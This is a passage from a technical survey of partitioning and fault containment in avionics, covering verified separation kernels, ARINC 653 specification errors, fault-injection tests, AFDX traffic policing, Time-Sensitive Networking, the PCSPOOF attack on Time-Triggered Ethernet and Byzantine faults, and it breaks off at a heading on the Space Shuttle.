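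The remaining design left out the shared registers and added communication through the kernel, and its proof used about 20 lemmas. The separate computers could not run entirely alone, because they needed one another's messages, so Di Vito gave each its own memory but let them share a single record of the communication. His proof shows that a message from A to B has no unintended effect on the memory of a third partition, C. It does not cover whether the message is true, because if A sends B a wrong altitude, B receives the same wrong altitude on the separate computers and the equation still holds.

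A message from A to B could still be disrupted inside the kernel. Di Vito therefore built another model, in which the applications stay together and each port has its own imaginary kernel. He proved that traffic through one port does not disturb traffic through another. He points out that this shows only that the ports are independent, not that they work correctly. A port that lost every message could still be independent of the others.

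None of the models covers timing, and none combines shared registers with communication, although an ordinary flight computer has both. They also assume that the memory allocation is correct. In the example, two applications had permission to use location 1001, which breaks the access rule, so the theorem doesn't apply. If an integrator made the same mistake in the configuration tables, the proof would not guarantee isolation.

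### Errors in ARINC 653

A kernel that follows its specification exactly can still go wrong if the specification contains a mistake. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards*, looked for such mistakes in the main part of ARINC 653. They used Event-B, a modelling method that describes a system as a set of events, each with the conditions for it to happen and the changes it makes.

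The standard describes the operating system twice, once in prose and once in pseudo-code, a structured outline of what each service does. The researchers turned the prose into one model and the pseudo-code for all 57 services into a more detailed one, then tried to prove that the two models never conflict. They also checked 27 safety properties, such as that a queue never holds more messages than its limit. This produced 1,791 statements to prove. Software proved 1,491 automatically, and the researchers guided it through the other 300.

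They found three errors in the pseudo-code:

- A program that sends a message to a full queue may wait for space. When space became free, the service did not put the message in the queue, so the message was lost.
- A service for receiving a message from a buffer inside a partition did not remove the message afterwards, so the buffer might stay full.
- A process that had started with a delay, and that another process had then suspended, became ready to run as soon as it was resumed, even if the delay had not ended.

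They also found three places where the prose left out a way for a process to change state.

Only the lost message affects communication between partitions, and none of the errors would let one partition write into another's memory. They would make an application unreliable, just as a bug in its own code would. A programmer might well notice that a receive service never empties its buffer, so a faulty outline may not have led to faulty products. Zhao and colleagues left checking actual operating systems for these errors to later work.

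The study also covered less than a proof of isolation would. It did not model memory protection, for which the standard defines no services, or the details of switching between partitions. It checked only properties of the form "this never happens". The researchers' tools could not readily handle others, such as "a waiting message is eventually delivered".

### Proofs of working kernels

A separation kernel is a kernel whose main job is to keep partitions apart and control the messages between them. In *High-Assurance Separation Kernels*, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017) compared 20 of them from industry and universities. Every kernel whose code size they could find had fewer than 10,000 lines.

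Researchers had by then proved properties of several kernels. The most complete case was seL4, which researchers had verified from its top-level specification down to the machine code, according to Zhao and colleagues. A proof that reaches machine code also covers errors the compiler introduces, which a proof about a design, like Di Vito's, cannot.

Other proofs covered less. Cesarano and colleagues cite one for memory management in the commercial kernel PikeOS and one for fault containment in INTEGRITY-178B, a kernel used in avionics. Researchers also verified the partitioning that Rockwell Collins's AAMP7G processor did in hardware.

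For seL4, PikeOS, INTEGRITY-178B and the AAMP7G, researchers used a later version of noninterference that can allow partition A to influence partition C through B but not directly. This solves much of the problem Di Vito had with the original version. If the configuration tables list a channel from A to B and another from B to C, the proof allows A to influence C only through B.

All such proofs depend on a model of the machine. In their analysis of information leaks, Zhao and colleagues assumed a single processor core and a kernel that ignores interrupts while it runs, so that each kernel call is one indivisible step. On several cores, calls can overlap, and in 2017 Zhao and colleagues listed multicore processors among the main challenges for the field. Some automatic tools verify one arrangement of partitions at a time, so the integrator would have to repeat the analysis after changing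 the configuration tables. A proof written with a theorem prover can cover every arrangement that meets its assumptions, but it takes much more human work.

That work limited how widely engineers used such proofs. In 2022, Cesarano and colleagues considered formal methods the most comprehensive way to verify isolation, but they found the cost excessive and the methods unsuitable for software of more than about 10,000 to 15,000 lines. Security certification required formal methods only at the highest levels.

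By 2017 many separation kernels were hypervisors. A hypervisor gives each partition a virtual copy of the whole computer, so the partition can run an entire operating system such as Linux. Andersson and colleagues called the lack of verified hypervisors a key missed opportunity for avionics and recommended more research on them.

### Injecting faults

Engineers can also test isolation through fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and observing the effects. Such a test has to cover the other partitions as well as the one with the fault. Cesarano and colleagues propose running ordinary applications in those other partitions during the test, with a monitor that checks whether the applications' data or operation changes. They describe a design for this but report no results.

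One approach is to have an application call the kernel with bad values. This directly tests partitioning's main purpose, because the calls imitate an application with a design error. *A robustness testing campaign for IMA-SP partitioning kernels* (2015) applied the approach to XtratuM, a kernel for spacecraft computers, on a LEON3 processor. The method chooses faulty inputs by data type. For a number, a tester might try zero, a negative value and the largest value that fits. The European space industry was becoming interested in partitioned computers. Grixti, Sammut and colleagues, who also studied XtratuM in *Separation Kernel Robustness Testing*, considered the dependability of such kernels a key factor in whether European Space Agency projects could use them.

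Another approach is to imitate a hardware fault inside the kernel. Cinque, De Simone and Marchetta (2022) did this in *Certify the Uncertified* with Jailhouse, an open-source hypervisor they were assessing for use in cars. They used a small computer board with two processor cores. One ran Linux, and the other ran FreeRTOS, a simple real-time operating system, with small tasks including blinking a light and doing arithmetic.

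The researchers added a few lines of code to Jailhouse that flipped a random bit in a random processor register while the hypervisor was handling a request or an exception from a partition. In the medium-intensity tests, this happened once in every 100 calls to the chosen function. In the high-intensity tests, it happened once in every 50 calls and affected several registers. Each test lasted one minute.

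In most runs of the medium-intensity tests on exceptions from the FreeRTOS partition, the partition kept working correctly. In 30 per cent, the fault spread and crashed the whole system, including Linux. In a few runs, Jailhouse stopped the FreeRTOS core and Linux carried on, which is how containment should work.

When the researchers injected faults on the FreeRTOS core in the high-intensity tests, Jailhouse created the partition and reported it as running, but the partition did nothing. A health monitor that relied on this report would not have restarted it. The researchers could recover only by destroying and recreating the partition.

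The 30 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate how often an aircraft's partitioning would fail, because Jailhouse was an uncertified beta version, the paper does not give the number of runs, and the bit flips were far more frequent than radiation would cause. The faults were also in the hypervisor, not an application, so the result shows how much isolation depends on the kernel's own registers but does not show that a badly written program in one partition could crash the other. The crashes are still failures of containment by Rushby's comparison with separate computers, because a bit flip in one computer's processor would not have stopped a function running on another.

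Tests can also reveal effects much smaller than a crash. *Timing Covert Channel Analysis of the VxWorks MILS Embedded Hypervisor* (2021) reports experiments on a commercial hypervisor, done with a laboratory licensed for security certification. The experiments showed that a malicious program in one partition could send information to another partition without using a permitted channel. In such a timing channel, the sender varies how it uses a shared resource, and the receiver detects the resulting differences in timing.

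A receiver can read such a signal only if the sender's behaviour changes something the receiver can measure, so the partitions in the tested configuration were not strictly protected from each other. They may still have been safely protected, because an aircraft function can tolerate small changes in timing if engineers can show that even the largest leaves it enough time to finish.

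## Containing faults on shared aircraft networks, from the 1990s

Partitions on different computers can also disturb one another through the network. Under Rushby's gold standard, every message between partitions would have a dedicated line. Linking every pair among 50 computers would take 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 lines, which is more wire than an aircraft can carry, so designers let computers share a bus or a network of switches. Rushby argues that the shared network needs its own partitioning.

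### The babbling node

The worst fault on a shared bus occurs when a node (a computer and its network interface) transmits without stopping. Engineers call this a "babbling idiot" fault. All the nodes use the same wires, so one babbling node can block every message on the bus, including those between healthy nodes.

If the fault is in one partition's program, the kernel limits the damage by letting the program transmit only during its own windows. The program's messages may still collide with messages from other computers or flood the receiving computers. A fault in the processor or the interface can cause transmissions at any time.

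A second bus is not a reliable remedy, since a faulty node may babble on both. The usual rules for taking turns don't help much either. On classic Ethernet, nodes whose messages collide wait a random time and try again, so even a healthy network can guarantee only a probability that a message will get through. CAN, a bus designed for cars, lets the lowest-numbered message go first, so a faulty node that keeps sending low-numbered messages can hold up all the others.

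Rushby concludes that the only certain way to prevent babbling is to put a separate component, which must fail independently, between each node and the bus. This component also needs a way to distinguish legitimate messages from babbling. If nodes transmit at fixed times, a clock and a copy of the schedule are enough. If they transmit in response to events, the component can confirm that an event happened only by receiving the same data as the node and repeating its computation, which requires a second processor for every node. A cheaper option is to limit how often each node may transmit. ARINC 629, another data bus on the Boeing 777, does this by making a node wait for a set period after each message.

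### Fixed schedules and bus guardians

In *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Rushby (2001) examined four buses that rely mainly on fixed schedules. On such a bus, every node has the same timetable and a synchronised clock, and transmits only in its own slots. Messages don't need explicit addresses, because the time of a message identifies both its sender and its receivers. Rushby calls such addresses "a partition violation-in-waiting" in his workshop slides. Omitting them also removes the hazard of a faulty node sending data to the wrong partition or under another node's name.

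The schedule works only if the nodes' clocks agree. Ordinary clocks drift apart, so the nodes must keep correcting them, without letting one faulty clock throw off the others. In the Time-Triggered Architecture (TTA), which Hermann Kopetz and colleagues developed in Vienna for cars and aircraft, each node compares when messages arrive with when the schedule expects them. Suppose a node finds differences of −2, 1, 3 and 90 microseconds (µs) from four clocks. A simple average would be 23 µs. In TTA, the node drops the largest and smallest values and averages the other two, which gives 2 µs. Tolerating one clock that can fail in any way requires at least four clocks in total, unless the nodes use digital signatures.

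SAFEbus, the bus inside the 777's AIMS cabinets, has the most thorough protection of the four. Each node has two interface units, each with its own copy of the schedule and its own clock synchronisation. Each unit can transmit on two of the bus's four sets of lines and read all four, and it controls its partner's access. If one unit keeps transmitting after its slot ends, its partner cuts it off. If the two units disagree, both go offline, so the other nodes only have to handle missing messages.

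The same arrangement protects the clocks. To synchronise, all the units send a four-bit pulse at nearly the same moment and set their clocks by the end of the combined pulse. A faulty unit might hold its pulse too long and delay the end of the combined pulse for everyone. Its partner limits the delay, which affects only two of the four sets of lines. Every unit combines the readings from all four. But each SAFEbus node cost a few hundred dollars in 2001, far too much for a car.

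TTA's original design used a cheaper bus guardian, an independent device that stops a node from transmitting outside its allotted time. The guardian had its own copy of the schedule and its own clock oscillator. But it was on the same chip as the interface it guarded, shared the interface's power supply, and relied on the interface for a signal at the start of each round of messages.

Sharing parts in this way can undo much of the benefit, just as linked failures did in the autothrottle and landing example. Rushby sets the target for a bus that serves several critical functions at less than one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an interface starts babbling once in 100,000 hours and an independent guardian fails to stop one such fault in a million. This node then causes the bus to fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹¹ per hour. If one babbling fault in a thousand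 comes from a power surge that also disables the guardian, the rate rises to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, a hundred times the target.

The interface and the guardian share a start signal, so if a faulty interface sends it at the wrong time, the guardian also opens the transmission window at the wrong time. The node's message may then collide with another node's. The other nodes exclude the faulty node because it has missed its own slot, but they may also exclude the healthy node whose slot it disrupted. The guardian limits how far the start signal can move, so Rushby considers this extremely unlikely, and the faulty node cannot do it repeatedly.

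A later version of TTA replaced the bus with a star, in which every node has its own cable to a central hub that contains the guardian. One guardian serves all the nodes, so designers can afford to give it its own clock synchronisation and full independence from the interfaces. The hub is a single point of failure, so there are two, which can be in different parts of the vehicle. Separating them also helps against physical damage. On a bus, all the redundant lines meet at every node, so damage at one node could cut them all.

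Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture*, tested both the bus and star layouts. They injected faults into a node using software and heavy-ion bombardment. On the bus, errors spread from the faulty node to correct ones, and some nodes ended up with different information about the system's state from the rest. TTA's protocol detects such disagreements and restarts the nodes in the minority. When the researchers repeated the experiments on the star, they observed no spread of errors.

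Two of the four researchers worked at the Vienna University of Technology, where TTA began, but their results for the bus were unfavourable to the university's own design. According to *Dependability assessment*, a European project that used both techniques between 2000 and 2002 also led to improvements in TTA's communication chips. The star's clean result covers only the faults the researchers injected. A guardian that checks only timing can still pass a signal that is slightly outside its electrical specification, so that some receivers accept it and others reject it.

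### Virtual links on the Airbus A380

On the A380, which entered service in 2007, Airbus took the other approach and limited how often each sender may transmit. Bredereke, in *A Survey of Time and Space Partitioning for Space Avionics*, cites a count of up to 30 shared computing modules on this aircraft, hosting 21 functions from 10 suppliers. The modules communicate over AFDX (Avionics Full-Duplex Switched Ethernet), which is defined in the ARINC 664 Part 7 standard. AFDX adapts ordinary 100 megabit per second (Mbit/s) Ethernet, so manufacturers can use much commercial Ethernet technology.

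Each computer has its own cable to a switch, a device that receives frames (Ethernet's units of transmission) and forwards them towards their destinations. The cable carries traffic in both directions at once, so frames don't collide. A babbling computer can fill its own cable, but it can harm the rest of the network only if the switch forwards everything the computer sends.

The switch uses virtual links to select which data to forward. Each virtual link is a one-way path from one source to one or more destinations, with a fixed bandwidth limit. Aviation Today's *Deterministic Ethernet for Avionics* (2008) compares it to the older ARINC 429 bus, which also carries data in one direction. Many virtual links can share a cable, whereas each ARINC 429 bus needs its own wires.

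Gutiérrez, Palencia and González Harbour (2012), in *Response time analysis in AFDX networks with sub-virtual links and prioritized switches*, describe the two numbers that set a link's bandwidth. One is the size of its largest frame. The other is the bandwidth allocation gap (BAG), the minimum time between frames, which can be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 milliseconds. A link that may send a 200-byte frame every 32 ms has a bandwidth of

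200 × 8 bits / 0.032 s = 50,000 bits per second, or 50 kbit/s

Each frame also needs 20 bytes' worth of time on the cable for a start pattern and a gap before the next frame, so the link occupies 55 kbit/s. The largest possible link, with a 1,518-byte frame every millisecond, occupies about 12.3 Mbit/s, so eight of them would nearly fill a cable.

To enforce the limit, the end system, which is the computer's network interface, holds each frame back until the gap has passed, and the switch then checks the same gap. AIM's *AFDX Training* (2010) calls these traffic shaping and traffic policing. Shaping limits a babbling partition, and because partitions can't share a virtual link, a program that floods its own link doesn't use up another program's allowance. Policing guards against a faulty end system, whose shaping may no longer work.

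A switch can police a link by keeping an account for it, measured in bytes. The account refills steadily, and each forwarded frame uses up some of it. If the account holds too little for the next frame, the switch drops that frame. For the 50 kbit/s link, the account refills at 200 bytes every 32 ms. Its maximum is 203.1 bytes rather than 200, so that the switch doesn't drop a frame for arriving up to half a millisecond early. The table shows what happens if a faulty end system sends a frame every 8 ms, four times as often as it should.

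| Time (ms) | Account when frame arrives (bytes) | Switch's action | Account afterwards (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 203.1 | Forwards the frame | 3.1 |
| 8 | 53.1 | Drops the frame | 53.1 |
| 16 | 103.1 | Drops the frame | 103.1 |
| 24 | 153.1 | Drops the frame | 153.1 |
| 32 | 203.1 | Forwards the frame | 3.1 |

The rest of the network still receives only 50 kbit/s from this link, even if the end system babbles at full speed. The switch then receives about 57,000 frames every second and forwards about 31 of them.

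If the faulty end system mixes good frames with garbage on the same link, the garbage may use up the allowance and the switch may drop the good frames. Other functions on the same computer may also lose their outgoing messages, because the babbling fills their shared cable. Designers deal with that as with any other hardware failure, by running copies of important functions on other computers.

AFDX frames carry addresses, the feature Rushby distrusted. The switches limit this risk with fixed routing tables, in which each virtual link has one permitted source. A switch drops any frame that comes from the wrong computer or is for a link that isn't in the table. The fixed tables make the network inflexible, and Bredereke notes that a technician has to update every affected node to change a route.

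Policing limits how much a sender transmits and when, but it does not check whether the data are true. Every switch on the route will therefore forward a wrong altitude target that stays within the link's limits. The age check on an ARINC 653 port does not check whether data are true either. A bandwidth limit also does not show whether a value is still current. That requires a separate check, which could stop working on Boeing 787s left powered on for weeks. Rushby assigns babbling to the shared platform because no single function can control it, but considers a failed sensor more naturally the responsibility of the function that uses it.

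AFDX also has two complete networks. The end system numbers each frame and sends a copy over each, and the receiver keeps the first good copy and discards the other. A broken cable or dead switch therefore needn't interrupt a message.

### How late can a message be?

A bandwidth limit alone does not guarantee that a message arrives on time. Frames from different virtual links may be ready at the same moment, and all but one have to wait. The resulting variation in delay is called jitter. ARINC 664 limits the jitter that an end system may add to any of its links:

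jitter ≤ 40 µs + Σ (20 + Lᵢ) × 8 / N

jitter ≤ 500 µs

Here Lᵢ is the largest frame on link i in bytes, and N is the cable's speed in bits per second. The sum is the time it takes to send one frame of the largest size from each of the end system's links. The 40 µs allows for variation in the hardware.

For ten links with 200-byte frames at 100 Mbit/s, the first formula gives 40 + 10 × 17.6 = 216 µs. The end system could have up to 26 such links without exceeding 500 µs, but only three with the largest possible frames. The system integrator has to check that every end system stays within the limit.

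The gap can cause a much longer wait. A frame on the 32 ms link may have to wait for the whole gap, then up to 0.5 ms for jitter and 0.15 ms in the hardware, so it could take 32.65 ms to leave the computer. If the program splits a long message into three frames, the last could take 3 × 32 + 0.65 = 96.65 ms. Programmers therefore need to choose a gap that suits the deadline as well as the amount of data.

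Frames then queue again in the switches. Ridouard, Scharbarg and Fraboul (2007), in *Stochastic network calculus for end-to-end delays distribution evaluation*, describe the problem as proving that no switch queue will overflow and that the network will lose no frames. Testing can't prove this, because the worst combination of arrivals may never occur during a test. Engineers certifying the A380's main network used network calculus, a mathematical method that gives an upper limit on the delay for every possible combination.

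The method uses two curves. An arrival curve gives the most traffic that can reach a queue in any period of length t. *Incorporating TSN/BLS in AFDX for Mixed-Criticality Avionics Applications* (2017), a study of adding more classes of traffic to AFDX, uses the standard form

α(t) = r × t + b

where r is the long-term rate and b is the largest burst that can arrive at once. A service curve gives the least traffic that the switch is certain to send. A simple one assumes that the switch may wait for a time T and then sends at rate R. The longest delay is the greatest horizontal distance between the two curves. As *Network Calculus-based Timing Analysis of AFDX networks incorporating multiple TSN/BLS traffic classes* (2019) sets out, this gives

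delay ≤ b / R + T

queue ≤ b + r × T

provided that r is not greater than R.

Suppose 50 links like the one above leave a switch by the same cable. In the worst case, a frame from each arrives at once, so b = 50 × 220 × 8 = 88,000 bits. Their combined rate r is 50 × 55,000 = 2.75 Mbit/s. With R = 100 Mbit/s and T = 100 µs, the delay is at most 880 + 100 = 980 µs. The queue never exceeds 88,275 bits, so a buffer of about 11 kilobytes can't overflow. Half a millisecond of jitter in the arrivals would add about 14 µs to the delay. Waiting in one switch can bunch traffic more closely, so engineers use the larger burst, b + r × T, in the calculation for the next switch.

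The limit is safe but may be too pessimistic. If ten of the links come from the same computer, their frames arrive one after another on one cable, not all at once. An overestimate may lead the manufacturer to install more hardware than the aircraft needs. Gutiérrez and colleagues list methods that find the exact worst case, but these work only for small networks, one of them for up to 50 virtual links. Other methods estimate how likely each delay is. They describe normal operation more realistically but do not guarantee a maximum delay.

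Policing and the delay calculation depend on each other. The calculation assumes that every sender keeps to its limit. Without policing, one babbling end system could exceed its limit and invalidate the result for every link that shares a queue with it.

### When the shared clock failed

Time-Triggered Ethernet carries both scheduled and ordinary Ethernet traffic on the same cables and switches. NASA's Orion capsule and the European Ariane 6 rocket use it. Critical devices transmit in reserved time slots, and ordinary devices, called best-effort devices, use the remaining time. A best-effort device should not be able to disturb the critical devices' clocks or messages, no matter what it does.

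The switches enforce this by storing the two kinds of traffic separately and rejecting any critical message that isn't in the schedule, so a babbling best-effort device can only crowd out other best-effort traffic. Researchers had also formally verified the clock synchronisation protocol, covering malicious behaviour by one critical device and any number of best-effort ones. According to the University of Michigan (2022), engineers had considered the combination safe for more than a decade.

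Loveless, Phan and colleagues showed in *PCSPOOF* that the isolation could fail. A single malicious best-effort device, connected to only one of the redundant networks, could make critical devices accept false synchronisation messages. The attack relied on the switches' electrical behaviour, which the protocol's logic did not protect against.

On a test network, a single false message could make critical devices lose synchronisation for up to a second, and about 20 messages in a row then failed to arrive. In one set of tests, messages due every 25 ms arrived up to 65 ms apart. Some aircraft systems need new data every 40 ms, according to a figure the researchers cite. Rushby had suggested 10 ms as a reasonable goal for restarting a failed bus.

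The redundant networks did not help, because the devices used the same synchronised time on all of them. The false message was therefore a common-mode fault, a single cause that makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. In the worst case, every critical device lost synchronisation, including those that never received the false message.

The team also simulated a mission in which an Orion capsule docks with a robotic spacecraft, using a real avionics testbed and some Orion flight software. The capsule docked when there was no attack, but under attack it left its planned path, passed about 115 metres beneath the other spacecraft and drifted away.

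An attacker would need to connect a specially built device, so these results are little help in estimating how often accidental faults would have such effects. The researchers also knew of no airliner that shared switches between the passenger cabin and critical systems. But this was still a failure of containment by the gold standard, because a device on its own dedicated line could not have upset the flight computers' clocks. The failure also undermined the practice of leaving best-effort devices, including experiments that university students built for NASA spacecraft, out of safety reviews. This had saved work, but it relied on the isolation.

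Loveless and colleagues informed NASA, the European Space Agency, Airbus Defence and Space and other users. Several of them began to adopt the suggested remedies, which include fibre-optic cables, which don't carry electrical interference, and cryptographic checks on the origin of messages. The committee responsible for the Time-Triggered Ethernet standard also began revising it.

AFDX avoids this weakness because its end systems don't need a common clock, but its delays are longer and vary more. Time-Triggered Ethernet can deliver messages within hundreds of microseconds with almost no jitter, which makes it better suited to fast control loops.

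### Time-Sensitive Networking

Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN) is a family of IEEE Ethernet standards used in aircraft, factories, cars and professional audio. A single TSN switch can enforce both a schedule and a rate limit.

Frames leaving a switch wait in up to eight queues, each with a gate. A repeating schedule sets which gates are open, so critical frames can have the cable to themselves during their slots (*P4-TAS*, 2025). The switch checks each incoming stream of frames separately, in three stages (*Impact of Packet Loss and Timing Errors on Scheduled Periodic Traffic*, 2025). A filter identifies the stream and can reject oversized frames, a gate drops frames that arrive at the wrong time, and a meter limits the stream's rate and bursts.

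Suppose a stream's gate is open from 10.0 to 10.2 ms in each cycle. The switch drops a frame that arrives at 10.5 ms, even if the sender is well within its rate limit. AFDX policing might have let that frame pass. The gate does much the same job as the guardian in TTA's central hub, and like the guardian it needs accurate clocks, because a switch whose clock is wrong may drop correct frames.

Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN) has so many options that two compliant devices may not work together. A profile solves this by specifying which options a particular industry should use. IEEE (2025) released the aerospace profile, IEEE 802.1DP, on 7 November 2025. SAE International developed it jointly with IEEE and calls it AS6675. The profile also covers IEEE's network security standards.

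*SAE AS6675/ IEEE P802.1DP TSN Profile for Aerospace Status Overview* (Jabbar, 2024) describes two versions of the profile. Jabbar edits the profile and works at GE, an avionics supplier. The asynchronous version is meant to match what current Ethernet-based aircraft networks do. It suits systems with cycles longer than about 50 ms, relies on rate limits, and doesn't need synchronised clocks. Its policing differs slightly from that of ARINC 664. Jabbar notes that simplicity is valuable here because certification is a burden.

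The synchronous version is for cycles of around 1 ms and for combining traffic of different importance on one network. It adds scheduled gates and a common clock, and could replace some older buses that don't use Ethernet. In March 2024 the working group was still finishing the part that keeps the clock correct when components fail. Given *PCSPOOF*, this part seems to need the most scrutiny.

Engineers still have to calculate delay limits for each aircraft's network. *Network Calculus Results for TSN* (2025) introduces the mathematics for doing so. The IEEE Standards Association's *Time-Sensitive Networking for Aerospace Onboard Ethernet Communications* quotes a GE Aerospace manager who expects the profile to replace custom designs with a common approach.

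Most early users were military. Jabbar (2025), in *IEEE P802.1DP/SAE AS6677 Update*, reported that the US Army's ground vehicle programme had chosen the profile for current and future vehicles, and that some military helicopter programmes already required it. Suitable switches were on the market by September 2025, but the industry was still discussing how to test and certify conformance to the profile.

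## Byzantine faults in real aircraft and spacecraft, documented from 2003

Bus guardians and traffic policing stop a node from transmitting too much or at the wrong time. They may not stop a slightly abnormal message that one receiver accepts and another rejects or reads differently. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) collects such cases from real systems and defines a Byzantine fault as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers. Kevin Driscoll, one of the Honeywell engineers behind SAFEbus, repeats this definition in *Validation and Verification of Safety-Critical Integrated Distributed Systems* (2011).

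Byzantine faults matter most to redundant computers, which have to agree with one another. If three copies of a flight control program hold different values for the same airspeed, each may classify the others as failed.

### The Byzantine generals problem

Byzantine faults take their name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. They must agree on one plan, but some may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues. In an aircraft, the generals are computers, the messengers are data links, and a traitor is any faulty node, whether or not the fault has a malicious cause.

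Suppose three computers vote on whether an airliner has landed, so that they raise the spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) only on the ground. As the wheels touch the runway, computer A votes "ground" and computer B, which read its sensors a moment earlier, votes "air". Both are healthy. Computer C is faulty, and its vote reaches A as "ground" and B as "air". A and B each count a two-to-one majority for their own vote, so they act on opposite conclusions.

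To prevent this, the computers need interactive consistency, which has two conditions. All healthy receivers must end up with the same value for each sender, and if the sender is healthy, that must be the value it sent.

Three nodes can't guarantee both conditions, even if A and B compare what they received from C. Suppose A has "ground" from C, but B reports that C sent "air". Either C sent two different values, or C sent "ground" to both and B is relaying it wrongly. A must accept "ground" in the second case, because C is healthy, and it receives the same messages in the first case, so it accepts "ground" there too. By the same reasoning, B accepts "air" in the first case, and the two healthy computers disagree. Further exchanges don't help, because a faulty node may keep sending messages that fit both explanations.

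Lamport and colleagues proved that nodes exchanging unsigned messages can be guaranteed to agree only if more than two-thirds of them are working correctly. A system therefore needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f faulty ones, and in the worst case it needs f + 1 rounds of messages. Tolerating one faulty node requires four nodes and two rounds.

In this example, D sends a value to A, B and C in the first round. In the second, each of them relays what it received to the other two. Each then takes the majority of its three values.

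| Faulty node | Receiver | Round 1: from D | Round 2: relayed values | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | A | Ground | Ground from B, air from C | Ground |
| D | B | Ground | Ground from A, air from C | Ground |
| D | C | Air | Ground from A, ground from B | Ground |
| B | A | Ground | Air from B, ground from C | Ground |
| B | C | Ground | Ground from A, air from B | Ground |

When D is faulty, the three healthy receivers hold the same set of values, so they reach the same answer. If D sent each of them a different altitude, no value would have a majority, but they could all take the middle one. When B is faulty, it can corrupt only one of the three values that A and C each hold. The method guarantees that the healthy receivers agree, but not that the agreed value is correct, so it does not catch a sensor error that looks the same to every receiver.

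Sending D's value takes 3 messages in the first round and 3 × 2 = 6 in the second. If each of the four computers shares a value this way, the total is 36 messages, compared with 12 if they exchange values without relaying them. To tolerate two faulty nodes, seven computers need 6 + 6 × 5 + 6 × 5 × 4 = 156 messages for each value. A computer can pack many relayed values into one message, but the network must still carry the data, and every computer must wait for the last round.

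Unforgeable signatures remove the need for a fourth node. If C signs both "ground" and "air", A and B can show each other the two signed messages and both discard C's vote. According to *A real-world Byzantine failure* (Driscoll, 2021), a post to a system safety mailing list, the Boeing 777's AIMS cabinets have full protection against Byzantine faults. Its flight control system has only a mechanism similar to signed messages, and engineers can prove less about what that mechanism covers. The flight control designers learned of the problem late, when the data network no longer had enough spare bandwidth for a full exchange.

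### How ordinary hardware produces the fault

Digital circuits represent 0 and 1 with two ranges of voltage, and a receiver may read a voltage in the band between them as either value. Driscoll points out in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a set of slides on rare failures, that this band can be wider than either range. Each receiver has its own threshold within the band, which depends on manufacturing differences, temperature, supply voltage and interference from nearby signals. If a weak transmitter produces 1.4 volts, a receiver with a threshold of 1.3 volts reads a 1 and a receiver with a threshold of 1.5 volts reads a 0, although neither receiver is faulty.

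Timing can be ambiguous in a similar way. A message that arrives at the edge of its slot may be on time by one receiver's clock and early by another's. Engineers call both kinds slightly-out-of-specification faults.

Parts often deteriorate gradually, and a signal that drifts from good to bad has to pass through this narrow region on the way. Driscoll calls these sliding failures and argues that they make Byzantine faults more likely than designers expect.

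Error-detecting codes help less than they seem to. The simplest code is a parity bit, which makes the number of 1s in a message even. Suppose a message has three data bits and a parity bit, and the second and fourth bits are at a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1. A receiver with a low threshold reads 0101, and one with a high threshold reads 0000. Both readings have an even number of 1s and pass the check, but the first receiver gets the data 010 and the second gets 000.

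A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a longer and much stronger code, but it has the same weakness. In *"Schrodinger's Probability" for Error-Checking Codes*, Pike (2009) follows up on the 2003 paper by examining the probability that two receivers get different data with valid CRCs. A 16-bit CRC misses about one random corruption in 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so a transmitter that sends 25 bad messages a second would produce an undetected error about every 44 minutes. Real faults don't corrupt bits at random, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

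A perfect error-detecting code would not solve the problem either. If one receiver reads a message correctly and another detects an error and discards it, the code has worked at both receivers, but only one has the data.

### Heavy ions and the TTP/C network

The clearest laboratory evidence comes from TTP/C, the communication protocol of the Time-Triggered Architecture. *Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol* (2003) describes experiments on clusters of four and five nodes that shared a bus. The researchers exposed the prototype communication chip in one node to heavy ions, which flipped bits in its registers and memory. Faults in that node could disrupt healthy nodes and bring down the whole cluster.

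NASA's *Test Stories*, a page on failures of agreement, reports many thousands of runs and attributes several system failures to Byzantine faults. In the most common Byzantine failure, a corrupted timing register made the node transmit slightly too early or too late.

In an example with invented numbers, each node accepts a message up to 10 µs early by its own clock. Faulty node A transmits 10.5 µs early. The clocks of B and C run 1 µs ahead, so the message seems 9.5 µs early and they accept it. The clocks of D and E run 1 µs behind, so it seems 11.5 µs early and they reject it.

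TTP/C also has a membership service that tracks which nodes are working correctly. After the split, nodes that disagree about A's message no longer accept one another's messages, so the cluster divides into A, B and C on one side and D and E on the other. Nodes in the minority must then stop transmitting, so D and E drop out although they are healthy, while A keeps transmitting. In several of the real tests, the timing fault persisted and the faulty node kept dividing the remaining nodes until the system failed.

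Driscoll (2011) notes that researchers had proved the protocol's components correct, but the combination failed. On its own, the clock synchronisation algorithm could have tolerated A's bad timing, but it depended on the membership service, which turned a small timing error into a lasting split. Sivencrona, Johannessen and Torin (2003), in *Protocol Membership in Dependable Distributed Communication Systems*, partly blame overly strict rules for handling faults. They also observed value faults, in which receivers got different data.

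This was a failure of partitioning as well as of redundancy. If a shared network loses coordination, every function that uses it may lose service, including those unrelated to the faulty node. Rushby therefore argues that partitioning across a network requires interactive consistency.

The experiments show that the problem can occur without an intelligent attacker or a carefully chosen fault. They can't show how often it would occur in service, because the researchers deliberately produced far more bit flips than an aircraft would experience. The researchers later reproduced the effects by injecting similar faults with software.

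The remedy was a star network with a central guardian. Ademaj and colleagues saw no errors spread on this layout. A central guardian can make one decision about a doubtful message for all receivers and can pass on a clean copy. It also handles every message, so engineers have to show that it can't turn a bad message into one with a valid CRC. NASA's page calls for exhaustive testing on this point. The guardian also gives less protection during start-up, according to Driscoll. Later TTP/C chips added parity checks and moved some internal instructions to permanent memory, which made them less sensitive to bit flips.

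### The Space Shuttle in May 2008

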